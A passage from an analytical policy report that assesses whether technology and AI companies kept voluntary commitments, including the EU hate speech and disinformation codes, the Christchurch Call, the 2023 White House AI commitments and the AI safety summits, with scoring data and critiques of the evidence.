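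Researchers could estimate the effect of Responsible Care partly because they could compare its members with the roughly nine in ten chemical companies that were not members. A similar comparison would be harder for the Seoul commitments because few leading AI developers remain outside them.

AI also has no good equivalent of pounds of a chemical released. Whether a model appears to have a dangerous capability depends on which test the company uses and how hard the testers try, and companies don't all run the same tests. Even with pollution, the choice of measure can reverse the result. Releases reported to Canada's national inventory fell by 30% by weight between 1993 and 1998, but Harrison and a colleague found a 9% rise after adjusting for toxicity.

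Chemical plants also change slowly, which gave researchers and reformers time. The association that runs Responsible Care had every member certified about five years after it announced certification. An AI developer may release many models in that time, so a similar reform would come too late for most of them.

Commercial stakes are probably the largest difference between Asilomar and frontier AI. Few biologists in 1974 stood to lose much money by waiting seven months. Berg later warned that scientists should settle such questions with the public early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. Company scientists already dominated frontier AI when the first safety pledges appeared in 2023, and a developer could lose its lead by waiting a few months.

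## Did large technology companies keep earlier promises made in shared forums?

Google, Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies had been making joint promises about their products for fifteen years before the first frontier AI pledges. They often kept promises to follow a procedure or respond within a set time, at least while someone was checking. They did worse on promises to share data with outsiders or explain how their systems rank content, and in several cases nobody outside the company could tell whether it had kept its promise.

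### Government demands and the Global Network Initiative

In 2008 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) with human rights groups, academics and investors. GNI's mission, according to its publication *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023), is to protect free expression and privacy when governments make demands of technology companies. Members promise, for example, to interpret each demand narrowly and to challenge those that look unlawful. They also agree to periodic independent assessments.

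The fourth round of assessments covered eleven companies in 2021 and 2022. Assessors read thousands of pages of documents, held 114 interviews with key staff and examined 88 cases, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). GNI's board then decided that all eleven were making good-faith efforts to follow the principles and were improving over time.

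This is better evidence than a company's own report, because someone from outside the company read internal documents and asked staff about real demands. But 88 cases is only eight per company, and Google alone receives tens of thousands of government requests for user data every six months. Good faith is a lenient standard, and companies hold seats on the board that applies it. When every member passes, the verdict also doesn't help outsiders tell a careful company from a careless one.

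Assessors could not see everything either. The Global Network Initiative (GNI)'s *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledged that these three founding companies withheld some information from their first assessments by claiming attorney-client privilege. Secrecy laws can also forbid a company to discuss national security demands with anyone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left GNI over these legal restrictions in October 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance.

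The Global Network Initiative (GNI) publishes its cases only in aggregate and makes some anonymous. Its *Assessment Reports* explains that this lets members keep resisting overbroad demands. That is a fair reason, since a government might retaliate against a company that publicized its resistance. But outsiders have to trust the board's judgement on whether members followed through, and have almost no evidence for estimating any effect.

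### Terrorist content after Christchurch

In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share digital fingerprints, called hashes, of terrorist images and videos. The next year they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which runs the shared database. When one company removes a video, it can add the hash, and the others can then check new uploads against it, but each company decides for itself what to remove.

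On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours and blocked 1.2 million of these during upload. About 300,000 copies were therefore posted before Facebook removed them, many of them edited in ways that its matching software missed.

Two months later New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, in which companies promised to prevent uploads of terrorist content, coordinate during attacks and review algorithms that might lead people towards such material.

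The first two promises led to concrete changes. Just before the launch, Facebook began to suspend people from live broadcasting after a single serious violation. GIFCT became an independent organisation and adopted a crisis protocol. Under the protocol, it alerts all members to an attack, and they quickly share hashes of the footage. GIFCT first used it in October 2019, after an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. When a gunman broadcast a shooting in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, the streaming service Twitch stopped the stream within two minutes of the first violence, but a copy on another site, Streamable, drew more than three million views.

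The timing suggests that the Christchurch attack and the Call together caused much of this, but their effects are hard to separate. Companies might have made the same changes after the attack without any pledge. They also faced a 2018 EU proposal, which became law in 2021, to make them remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order. Sharing hashes takes little effort and helps every company that wants the footage gone, so it resembles the engineering agreements that lasted.

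There is much less evidence that companies changed their recommendation algorithms, which affect how long people stay on a site and therefore how much it earns. In 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Twitter, Microsoft and the non-profit OpenMined started a project to build software that would let outside researchers study these algorithms without exposing users' data. The software could make checking possible, but it would not change what a platform recommends. Critics objected that they could not inspect GIFCT's hash database for wrongly listed material. GIFCT responded with yearly transparency reports and commissioned a human rights assessment, but the database stayed closed to the public.

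### The EU hate speech code

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a voluntary code with the European Commission. They promised to review most reports of hate speech within 24 hours and to remove illegal content. To test whether the companies keep these promises, civil society organisations spend about six weeks reporting posts they consider illegal. They report first as ordinary users and then, if the company ignores them, through special channels for trusted organisations (Michalon, 2025, *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*).

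Removal rates rose steeply at first and later became erratic, according to European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022):

| Share of reported posts removed | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 28.3% | 48.5% | 19.1% |
| May 2017 | 66.5% | 66.0% | 37.4% |
| January 2018 | 79.8% | 75.0% | 45.7% |
| February 2019 | 82.4% | 85.4% | 43.5% |
| June 2020 | 87.6% | 79.7% | 35.9% |
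| October 2021 | 70.2% | 58.8% | 49.8% |
| November 2022 | 69.1% | 90.4% | 45.4% |

Across all the companies tested, the rate fell from 71% in 2020 to 62.5% in 2021, and was 63.6% in 2022.

Facebook's rise of more than 50 points in just over a year is too large to dismiss as noise, but the code didn't necessarily cause it. In June 2017 Germany passed a law that threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million for failing to remove illegal posts, which gave Facebook a strong reason to prepare. The organisations, countries and platforms in the test also changed from round to round. YouTube's swing from 59% to 90% within about a year suggests that some of the later changes reflect which posts the testers happened to report.

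The code set no target for removals, and companies disputed some of the testers' judgements. In 2022 Facebook disagreed with 15.5% of the reports it received, and YouTube with 3%. If Facebook left up every post it disagreed about, those posts make up about half of the reported posts it did not remove.

The 24-hour promise is easier to score, and the companies kept it. But the share of reports they reviewed within a day fell from 90.4% in 2020 to 81% in 2021 and 64.4% in 2022. Each platform with enough reports to score stayed above the 50% pass mark, so a pass-or-fail score does not show this decline.

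A revised version of the code was first tested in late 2025. According to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), platforms again reviewed most reports within 24 hours, but every platform tested except X (formerly Twitter) classed a significant share of the reports as disputed or mistaken. Many of the mistakes apparently came from testers using the wrong reporting channel. The overall removal rate was 60.6% (Szczepanski, *Online Hate Moderation*, 2026). The Commission warns that this round cannot be compared with earlier ones because the method changed.

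By the testers' own count, Facebook removed 60.4% of posts, Instagram 39.2% and YouTube only 26.9% (INACH, 2026). INACH, the network of anti-hate organisations that coordinated the test, also reports in *ME 2026* (2026) that platforms were generally responding faster but were increasingly hiding posts in one country or limiting their visibility instead of deleting them. If testers count only deletions, a platform that uses these measures will look less active than it is.

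### The EU disinformation code

The first EU code on disinformation appeared in 2018. Reviewers found it vague and hard to verify. A much more detailed version followed in 2022, with 44 commitments divided into 128 measures. Companies chose which measures to sign up to and promised to report on them every six months.

*But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) scored the first reports under the new code, 859 pages that five platform companies published in early 2023. Two coders independently scored each measure from 1 (poor) to 3 (good), and the lead authors resolved disagreements. Google averaged 2.1, Meta and TikTok 2.0, Microsoft 1.9 and Twitter 1.0, the lowest possible score. Twitter left the code in May 2023. The other four companies omitted part of the written explanation for 49% of the measures that called for one, and some of the data for 58% of the measures that called for figures.

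Companies avoided some questions. When asked about tools that help people think critically about media, Instagram described a campaign about privacy settings and screen time. TikTok reported that fake accounts equalled 0.0067% of its monthly users, while Meta estimated about 5% for its own platforms. Companies scored lowest on support for researchers (1.6) and for fact-checkers (1.7).

These scores measure reporting, which was one of the promises, but not whether companies kept the others. Mündges and Park note that they did not systematically check the reports' accuracy.

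Later reviews found similar problems. *Commitments unfulfilled* (2024), by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), reported that most platforms needed to make significant changes. The network's members stood to gain from stronger commitments. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of researchers and fact-checkers across the EU, covered January to June 2024 in *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025). According to Desmarais (2025), in *Big Tech isn't doing enough to fight disinformation, EU body says*, EDMO assessed eight core commitments and found that Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok were not doing enough.

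Botan (2026), in *Accountability in name only*, compared the companies' reports with a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries. The fact-checkers described 50 agreements with platforms, of which 36 were with Facebook or Instagram and none was with LinkedIn. On average, the respondents rated their dealings with Meta and Google as good or fair and those with TikTok as poor, though only four agreements were with TikTok. They mainly complained that they rarely learned whether their work had led a platform to label a post or show it to fewer people, and without that information they could not say what their work had changed.

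### Signatories cut their promises before the audits

In 2025 the EU brought both codes under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. The codes remain voluntary, but independent auditors now check every year whether the largest signatories keep their commitments. Regulators can also use the codes as a benchmark when they judge compliance with the DSA, which allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The EU has since linked a voluntary code for general-purpose AI to a law in a broadly similar way.

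The disinformation code changed status on 1 July 2025, according to European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). That January the platforms had submitted new lists of the measures they accepted. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared them with the 2022 lists for eleven services:

| Average number of measures accepted per service | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
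|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting fact-checkers | 6.6 | 2.4 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 9.5 | 4.3 | −55% |
| Supporting researchers | 7.5 | 3.5 | −52% |
| Advertising next to disinformation | 6.6 | 4.1 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 10.0 | 6.7 | −33% |
| All measures, including the code's own administration | 76.8 | 52.8 | −31% |

Microsoft's three services each dropped more than half of their measures, while Facebook and Instagram dropped about 15%. Google Search and YouTube withdrew from all the fact-checking measures, which Google called neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable". LinkedIn also withdrew from them, saying they were disproportionate to its risks, although it had rated the risk from election misinformation as high in its own assessment. TikTok said it would keep some fact-checking commitments only if similar platforms did too, which matches the worry from the restraint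 game that a company will be at a disadvantage if it alone keeps its promise.

Some of the cuts had little practical effect. Google, Microsoft and TikTok said they did not need the political advertising measures because they banned political advertisements. But excluding political advertising only reduces the overall cut from 31% to 28%. The companies had also scored worst in 2023 on supporting researchers and fact-checkers, two of the three areas they cut most.

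The prospect of audits probably explains much of this retreat. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it dropped several measures, and complained that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague. The retreat also fits Raustiala's argument that governments promise more when the promise isn't binding. But American politics was changing in the same weeks. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and other companies may have felt freer to withdraw for reasons unrelated to EU law.

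Companies did not leave the hate speech code in comparable numbers. All four founding signatories, including X, were among the twelve services that signed the revised version, according to the European Commission's *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online +* (2025). The code's target also rose slightly, and companies now aim to review at least 67% of test reports within 24 hours, as Mondaq's *EU updates codes of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* reports. But the promise the Commission now tests covers reports from designated monitoring organisations, whereas the 2016 promise covered reports from users in general. Platforms also had less to gain by leaving this code than the disinformation code, because hate speech of this kind is already illegal and most disinformation is not.

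### The Munich accord on AI and elections

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, technology companies announced an accord on deceptive AI-generated content in that year's elections. Its 27 signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Their eight commitments included developing ways to label AI-made content, assessing their models for election risks and telling the public what they were doing. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) noted that more than four billion people would be able to vote that year.

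The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, examined what the companies had reported a year later. Its results are in Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The companies had three chances to document their work:

- In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to signatories, and 85% gave some information.
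- Fewer than half supplied an update for the accord's own website that September.
- Twelve of the 27 answered the Brennan Center in December.

Even the replies to Warner covered only 75% of the commitments on average. ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded on all three occasions. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific action against it.

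The higher response to Warner suggests that companies answer more readily when the person asking can write laws. Timing could also have mattered, because Warner asked before most of the American campaign and the Brennan Center asked after it.

This test was lenient because the Brennan Center accepted companies' claims without checking them, but harsh on companies that didn't report. The Brennan Center gave about two thirds of its "not met" ratings because a company had submitted no report, according to its *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), so some companies may have done work that earned no credit. The ratings are a reasonable measure of whether companies kept their promise to be transparent, but a weak measure of whether they kept the other seven promises.

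It also provides little evidence of the accord's effect. The Brennan Center cited Google's reply to Warner as its example of strong reporting. The reply included a €25 million contribution to media literacy and fact-checking. In 2021, Google had pledged the same sum to a European fund for that kind of work. If this was the same money, Google had promised it three years before the accord.

The accord had no audit and, as Just Security points out, few concrete benchmarks. In February 2025 its organiser, the Munich Security Conference, followed up with more discussion, helping to hold a roundtable on the accord with 25 representatives of companies, governments, universities and civil society.

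### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice with researchers and civil society. Members endorsed broad principles, so outsiders had few specific commitments to check.

The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI (PAI) in October 2020, after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, Access Now said it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" and that PAI had not led companies to consult civil society systematically. They also disagreed on policy, because Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance and PAI took no position on whether anyone should use the technology, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*.

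One year is a short time to see a company change, and Access Now could not observe decisions inside the member companies. Still, it had joined hoping to influence them and had no obvious motive to understate its success. In its annual report for 2020, the Partnership on AI said it had been at the centre of important conversations and supported an active coalition. This does not address Access Now's complaint, which was about what happened after the discussions.

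The Partnership's later guidance is easier to trace. In February 2023 it published a framework for the responsible use of AI-generated media, with Adobe, OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC among its first supporters. Supporters then wrote case studies about how they applied it. OpenAI's case study covered the labelling of images from its DALL-E model. These studies are evidence that companies used the guidance, or at least described their work in its terms. But the companies wrote the studies themselves, and many were adopting the same labelling practices through the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, so the studies can't show which body, if either, changed what the companies did.

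### What outside monitoring changed

Organisations that tested the hate speech code suspected that platforms worked harder during tests. The Commission told companies roughly when each round would be, and a sudden wave of reports from the same groups would have been easy to notice. One participant told Michalon that nobody in the relevant departments took sick leave or holidays during the tests. A Commission official conceded that companies probably knew when a test was running but doubted that this affected how they handled reports.

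Several groups therefore ran unannounced tests. In one project, the same organisations collected data during two official rounds and two unannounced rounds of their own. With few exceptions, platforms removed a larger share of posts within 24 hours during the official rounds, sometimes by a wide margin. The first unannounced test of 2021 found that companies mostly did worse on every indicator. A larger project monitored five platforms continuously during 2023 and 2024, covering between 1,700 and 7,200 cases for each, and found that most fell well short of their commitments.

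The unannounced tests took place at different times and often in fewer countries, so platforms' awareness of being tested may not explain the whole gap. Results varied widely between countries; in one set of tests, platforms assessed 98% of reports from Estonia and Slovakia but 2% of those from Romania. The testers also campaign against hate speech and had an interest in finding failures. Even so, different groups kept finding the same gap over several years, which is good evidence that monitoring improved platforms' behaviour mainly while it lasted.

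The code had a more lasting effect on who could get a platform's attention. In Michalon's 2022 survey of 23 participating organisations, about two thirds said the code had significantly or considerably developed their relations with platforms. One organisation had struggled to recover its trusted status with Instagram until the code made this easier. After TikTok joined in 2020, it approached the testing organisations to offer them trusted status. But privileged access helps ordinary users only indirectly. In 2022 the share of reported posts that platforms removed was 25 percentage points higher for reports made through trusted channels than for other reports, almost double the previous year's gap.

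Criticism from monitors also changed the text of the disinformation code, whose 2022 version adopted many of their suggestions. Its promises included indicators to measure whether disinformation was declining, but the signatories missed their own nine-month deadline.

Outsiders have since built such indicators. Science Feedback (2026) analysed about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. It measured how common misinformation was, how much influence repeat offenders had and whether they earned money from it. The results were consistent with those of an earlier round, which Science Feedback takes as a sign that they reflect lasting features of each platform. There is no sign yet of a large improvement, but the second round began only three months after the disinformation code came under the DSA. The study includes X, which left the code in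 2023, but comparing X with the other platforms can't show what the code changed, because nobody took the same measurements before the companies signed.

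## Did AI companies keep their 2023 promises to the White House?

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed later. These commitments are separate from the White House accord of September 2026. By the end of 2024 the sixteen had published evidence that they were doing about half of what they had promised, according to Wang and colleagues. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The scores are decent evidence of what companies disclosed, but weaker evidence of what they did. They provide very little evidence of whether the promises changed anything, because the study did not score the companies before they signed.

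### Eight promises and no monitor

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The table summarizes the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) and shows the average score Wang and colleagues later gave the companies on each.

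| Commitment | Yes-or-no items | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangers ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Help people recognize AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
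| Publish reports on models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change, and teach people about AI | 3 | 35% |

Some of the 2023 commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, according to Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023).

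The promises were also limited in scope. Where they mentioned particular models, the July text covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. The version for the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best. A September signatory might therefore owe a safety report on a model weaker than GPT-4, while a July signatory would not. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024 but do not report checking whether it was powerful enough for the promises to apply.

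None of the eight commitments required a company to withhold a model from release. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text did not explain how red-teaming results should affect release decisions. A company could test a model, find a serious danger and release the model anyway without breaking the red-teaming commitment.

### From a promise to a score

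Wang and colleagues scored companies on 30 items, each quoting the White House text, and wrote criteria for passing each one. They used only what companies had published by 31 December 2024. Their two scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of the judgements, largely because the commitments were vague and companies documented their work in varying detail.

The commitment on reporting flaws illustrates how Wang and colleagues scored the promises. Companies promised to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who disclose weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour, or to include AI in their existing bug bounty programmes. Wang and colleagues split this into two items. The first required a dedicated programme that was open to outsiders, covered the company's flagship model and rewarded reports of safety problems, with enough published for people to see how it worked. The second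 required the company to extend an existing programme to AI. Google had expanded its existing programme to pay for reports of attacks on generative AI, so it failed the first item and passed the second, scoring 50%.

Companies could keep this promise by starting a new bounty or extending an existing programme. Google had extended its programme but lost a point for not starting a new bounty, as did Adobe, Amazon and Meta. Inflection had started a new bounty but lost a point because it had no older programme to extend. If either route had been enough, the average on this commitment would have been 50% instead of 34%.

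Other items varied in how much they demanded. The White House text called for a detailed red-teaming regime, drawing on independent experts, for all major releases. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI passed the item on outside experts by taking part in one event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. IBM, which had hired an outside company to test its Granite models, failed because it published too little about how the testing worked. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but received no credit because it had not shown that they covered the required risks.

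The scores still have some use, but small differences between companies mean little, because a single item is worth 3.3 percentage points and many items could have been scored either way.

### What companies were willing to publish

The test is fairest for public reporting, because the companies had promised to publish this information. All sixteen described what their models could do, and all except Apple listed uses they considered inappropriate. Wang and colleagues note that the market rewards companies for describing capabilities, and listing banned uses presumably helps protect a company legally.

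Companies did much worse on the items that could embarrass them. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published safety evaluations for severe risks, such as help with making weapons. Five companies published the results of adversarial testing, and several others described only their methods. These are probably the clearest cases in the study of companies not following through, though the commitment let them withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

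Only Anthropic and OpenAI documented red-teaming that covered every risk on the White House's list. They were also the only companies to pass the item on sharing information with government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to their models. No company passed the item on helping citizens understand AI.

### Silence, secrecy and free points

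Giving no credit for unpublished work is hardest to justify for the security of model weights, because describing defences in detail could help a thief. Google failed the item on detecting insider threats because it didn't clearly indicate that it had such a programme for its Gemini models, though it would be surprising if it had none. Wang and colleagues reply that other companies could probably disclose more without harm, since at least one company passed each security item. That seems right if a company only has to say that a programme exists.

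A single sentence of documentation can change a score. Anthropic failed the item on limiting access to model weights because its policy discussed access controls without specifically mentioning weights. In July 2026, Anthropic reported on its voluntary commitments page that two-party controls and per-user access checks protect its models. That statement might be enough to pass the item today, whether or not Anthropic's security has changed since it was scored.

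The study also gives two averages for this commitment. The published version has 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its text. The difference is entirely due to Palantir. The appendix gives it full marks on security by default because, as far as the researchers know, it does not develop frontier models, while the text lists it among eleven companies that scored zero. Counting Palantir as zero gives 16.7%, and counting it as perfect gives 22.9%. The most sensible option is to leave it out, which gives 17.8%. (Versions of the paper also give the overall average as 52%, 53% or 54%. The item scores add up to 256 points out of 480, or 53.3%.)

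Automatic points for items that did not apply to a company were more common on the commitment about AI-made audio and images. Eight companies automatically passed all four of its items because their flagship models produced neither. Amazon also automatically passed the audio item, and Palantir's three automatic points on security bring the total to 36. Half of Palantir's 14 points were for items that did not apply to it. Excluding the 36 automatic points, the companies passed 220 of 444 items, just under 50%.

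The correction barely changes the overall average, but it lowers the labelling average from 92% to about 84% among the eight companies that made audio or images. That is still the highest average for any commitment. The high score is not very surprising, because six of those eight sat on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose labelling standard is the kind of agreement that companies tend to keep without enforcement. Apple had said it would label AI-generated images but had not shown that it was doing so, and it scored zero.

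Sometimes a score of zero reflects what a company did. The White House text asked companies to pay significant attention to whether models could copy themselves, and Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Meta tested for this. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company did not specifically test for self-copying, though it did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*.

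### The Frontier Model Forum and the early signatories

Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum. Its aims included identifying best practices and enabling standardized, independent evaluations. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members share unpublished information with one another, and the Forum issues technical reports on how to implement safety frameworks. Anthropic reports that in 2026 the Forum announced plans to share information with a wider range of outside organisations.

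The Forum's six members averaged 74.4% in Wang and colleagues' scoring, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those of September. These look like two findings but are largely the same one, because all six members signed in July:

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed July 2023, Forum members | 6 | 74.4% |
| Signed July 2023, not a member (Inflection) | 1 | 36.7% |
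| Signed September 2023, not members | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed July 2024, not a member (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |

The one early signatory outside the Forum scored below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but there is no sign in the data that signing early helped a company that stayed out of the Forum. Apple's score is hard to compare with the others because Apple signed only five months before the cut-off date.

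Members scored higher partly because the researchers awarded points for belonging to the Forum. Every member got one point for sharing information with other companies and another for belonging to a body that shares information on risks. Dropping those two items for every company shrinks the gap between members and non-members from 33.8 to 30.5 points.

Selection could easily explain most of the remaining difference between Forum members and the other ten companies. The members were large companies or leading AI developers, and many of the items cover work that such developers do, like testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The other ten included Adobe, which makes creative software, and Palantir, which had no flagship model of its own to score. Members probably had more safety staff and more to publish before the Forum existed.

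Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, ten months after the founders. Researchers may still be able to get better evidence by scoring the two companies' documents from before and after that date and checking whether they improved faster than the founders' documents did over the same period. Evidence from two companies would be weak, but this method would at least compare each company with its own earlier record.

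The Forum is also the best candidate for an effect of the commitments. The second commitment was to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards, and four signatories launched one five days later. Founding an industry body usually takes longer than that, so the companies had probably planned it before they signed. The public timing doesn't show whether the talks with the White House prompted the plan or the commitment described something already under way.

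### What other checks found

Journalists made two smaller assessments in 2024, a year after the first companies signed. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found evidence of technical work such as red-teaming and watermarking and of investment in safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, rewards for outsiders who report problems, and public reporting.

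Wang and colleagues think their results largely agree with Heikkilä's. But their scores for the six companies that replied to Heikkilä suggest a different ranking of which promises were kept best. Those companies averaged 67% on red-teaming, 75% on rewards for outside reports, 81% on public reporting and 83% on information sharing. Some of the disagreement may come from timing, since the scores include another five months of documents, and some from the automatic points for joining the Forum. It also matters who set the standard, because Heikkilä relied on short replies from the companies, with comments from outside researchers, whereas Wang and colleagues required documents that met fixed criteria.

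Transformer relied mainly on Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked AI companies' safety work. He judged that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For instance, the bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. His verdict seems more favourable than a score of 53%, but much of the difference comes from how one reads a vague promise. These companies kept their word if any bounty programme counts, but mostly did not if the programme has to cover the problems that matter most for safety.

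The two assessments contradict each other on one fact, whether OpenAI's bounty covered problems with its models. Stein-Perlman told Transformer that it did not. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on this commitment because they understood that it had expanded the programme to include such problems. A change to the programme between the two assessments probably doesn't explain the contradiction, because the document that Wang and colleagues cite dates from 2023, before Stein-Perlman made the criticism. OpenAI received the top score of 25 points, but some of those points may therefore be wrong.

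Published documents also don't always show when testing was rushed. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o model internally in a single week, according to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites. A whistleblower told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." This account does not conflict with the score from Wang and colleagues, which was for a later OpenAI model, o1. But rushed tests would be hard to detect with a method that scores companies on whether they documented their tests.

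### Did the commitments change anything?

Many signatories were already doing some of what they promised. The law firm Slaughter and May observed in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies would red-team their models before release anyway. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* suggested that the companies might already be following most of the commitments.

The study's own evidence supports this in a few cases. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children by belonging to a task force on child abuse material, and the document cited dates from 2019, four years before Salesforce signed. Meta earned two points based on 2022 documents about a climate research partnership and a deep-learning course. Scale AI earned one for a 2022 policy on prohibited uses. These can fairly be counted as follow-through, because the companies were doing what they had promised,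 but they can't be effects of a pledge made in 2023. Most of the other points rest on documents from 2023 or later, but a new document may describe an old practice, so the dates can identify some cases of selection but can't show how common it was.

Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once. To estimate the effect of the commitments, researchers would need to apply the same 30 items to what companies had published before July 2023. They would also need to score developers that never signed, because companies everywhere were publishing more about their models in these years. Naver and Samsung would be possible comparisons, at least until May 2024, when both signed the Seoul commitments.

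The scores are also getting old, since they describe models such as OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3, and companies have released many since. The commitments were meant to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, and they survived the cancellation of President Biden's executive order on AI. But at least one company has made them less prominent. In March 2025 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, reported that Anthropic had deleted the commitments from its website. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Wang and colleagues had praised Anthropic's page on voluntary commitments as a model for other companies. In the July 2026 version, the entries on risk assessment,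 information sharing and public reporting link that work to pledges made through the G7 and at Seoul, and do not mention the White House commitments.

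## Did AI companies do what they promised at the international summits?

The easiest summit promise to check is the one sixteen companies made in Seoul in May 2024, to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Ten of them had done so by the end of that February. The deadline almost certainly influenced when companies published, but there is much less evidence that it changed how they test or release models. The promises companies made at the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, were too vague to score, and most of those they made in New Delhi in 2026 are not due yet.

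### What companies agreed to at Bletchley

Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Several did, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The request was easy to meet because a company could describe what it was already doing.

Official accounts differ on what companies agreed to about government testing. The more detailed one is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair. It lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI among those who "recognised the importance" of working with governments to test the next generation of models. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations happen before and after release. The companies did not promise to hand over any particular model, and the statement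 gives no dates.

However, the UK government (2023) wrote in its summary of the whole summit that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next models before release. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak also announced that AI companies would give governments early access to their systems, though Perrigo (2023) wrote in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* that "details were light".

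Whether a company broke its promise depends on which account of the agreement one uses. A company that released a model without showing it to any government would have broken the agreement in the summary, but not the one in the detailed statement.

### Who got to test the models

In April 2024 Politico reported that most companies had not given Britain's new AI Safety Institute access to their models before release. Google DeepMind had done so, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, according to a summary in the AI Safety Newsletter. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it. Anthropic's Jack Clark called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

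Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected that companies could not satisfy a separate testing body in every country, and said Meta dealt mainly with the American institute. The detailed Bletchley statement partly supports his objection, because it calls for governments to make sure that models developed in their own countries are tested. Politico may also have missed some testing, because it relied on unnamed people and because companies and institutes are reluctant to discuss unreleased models.

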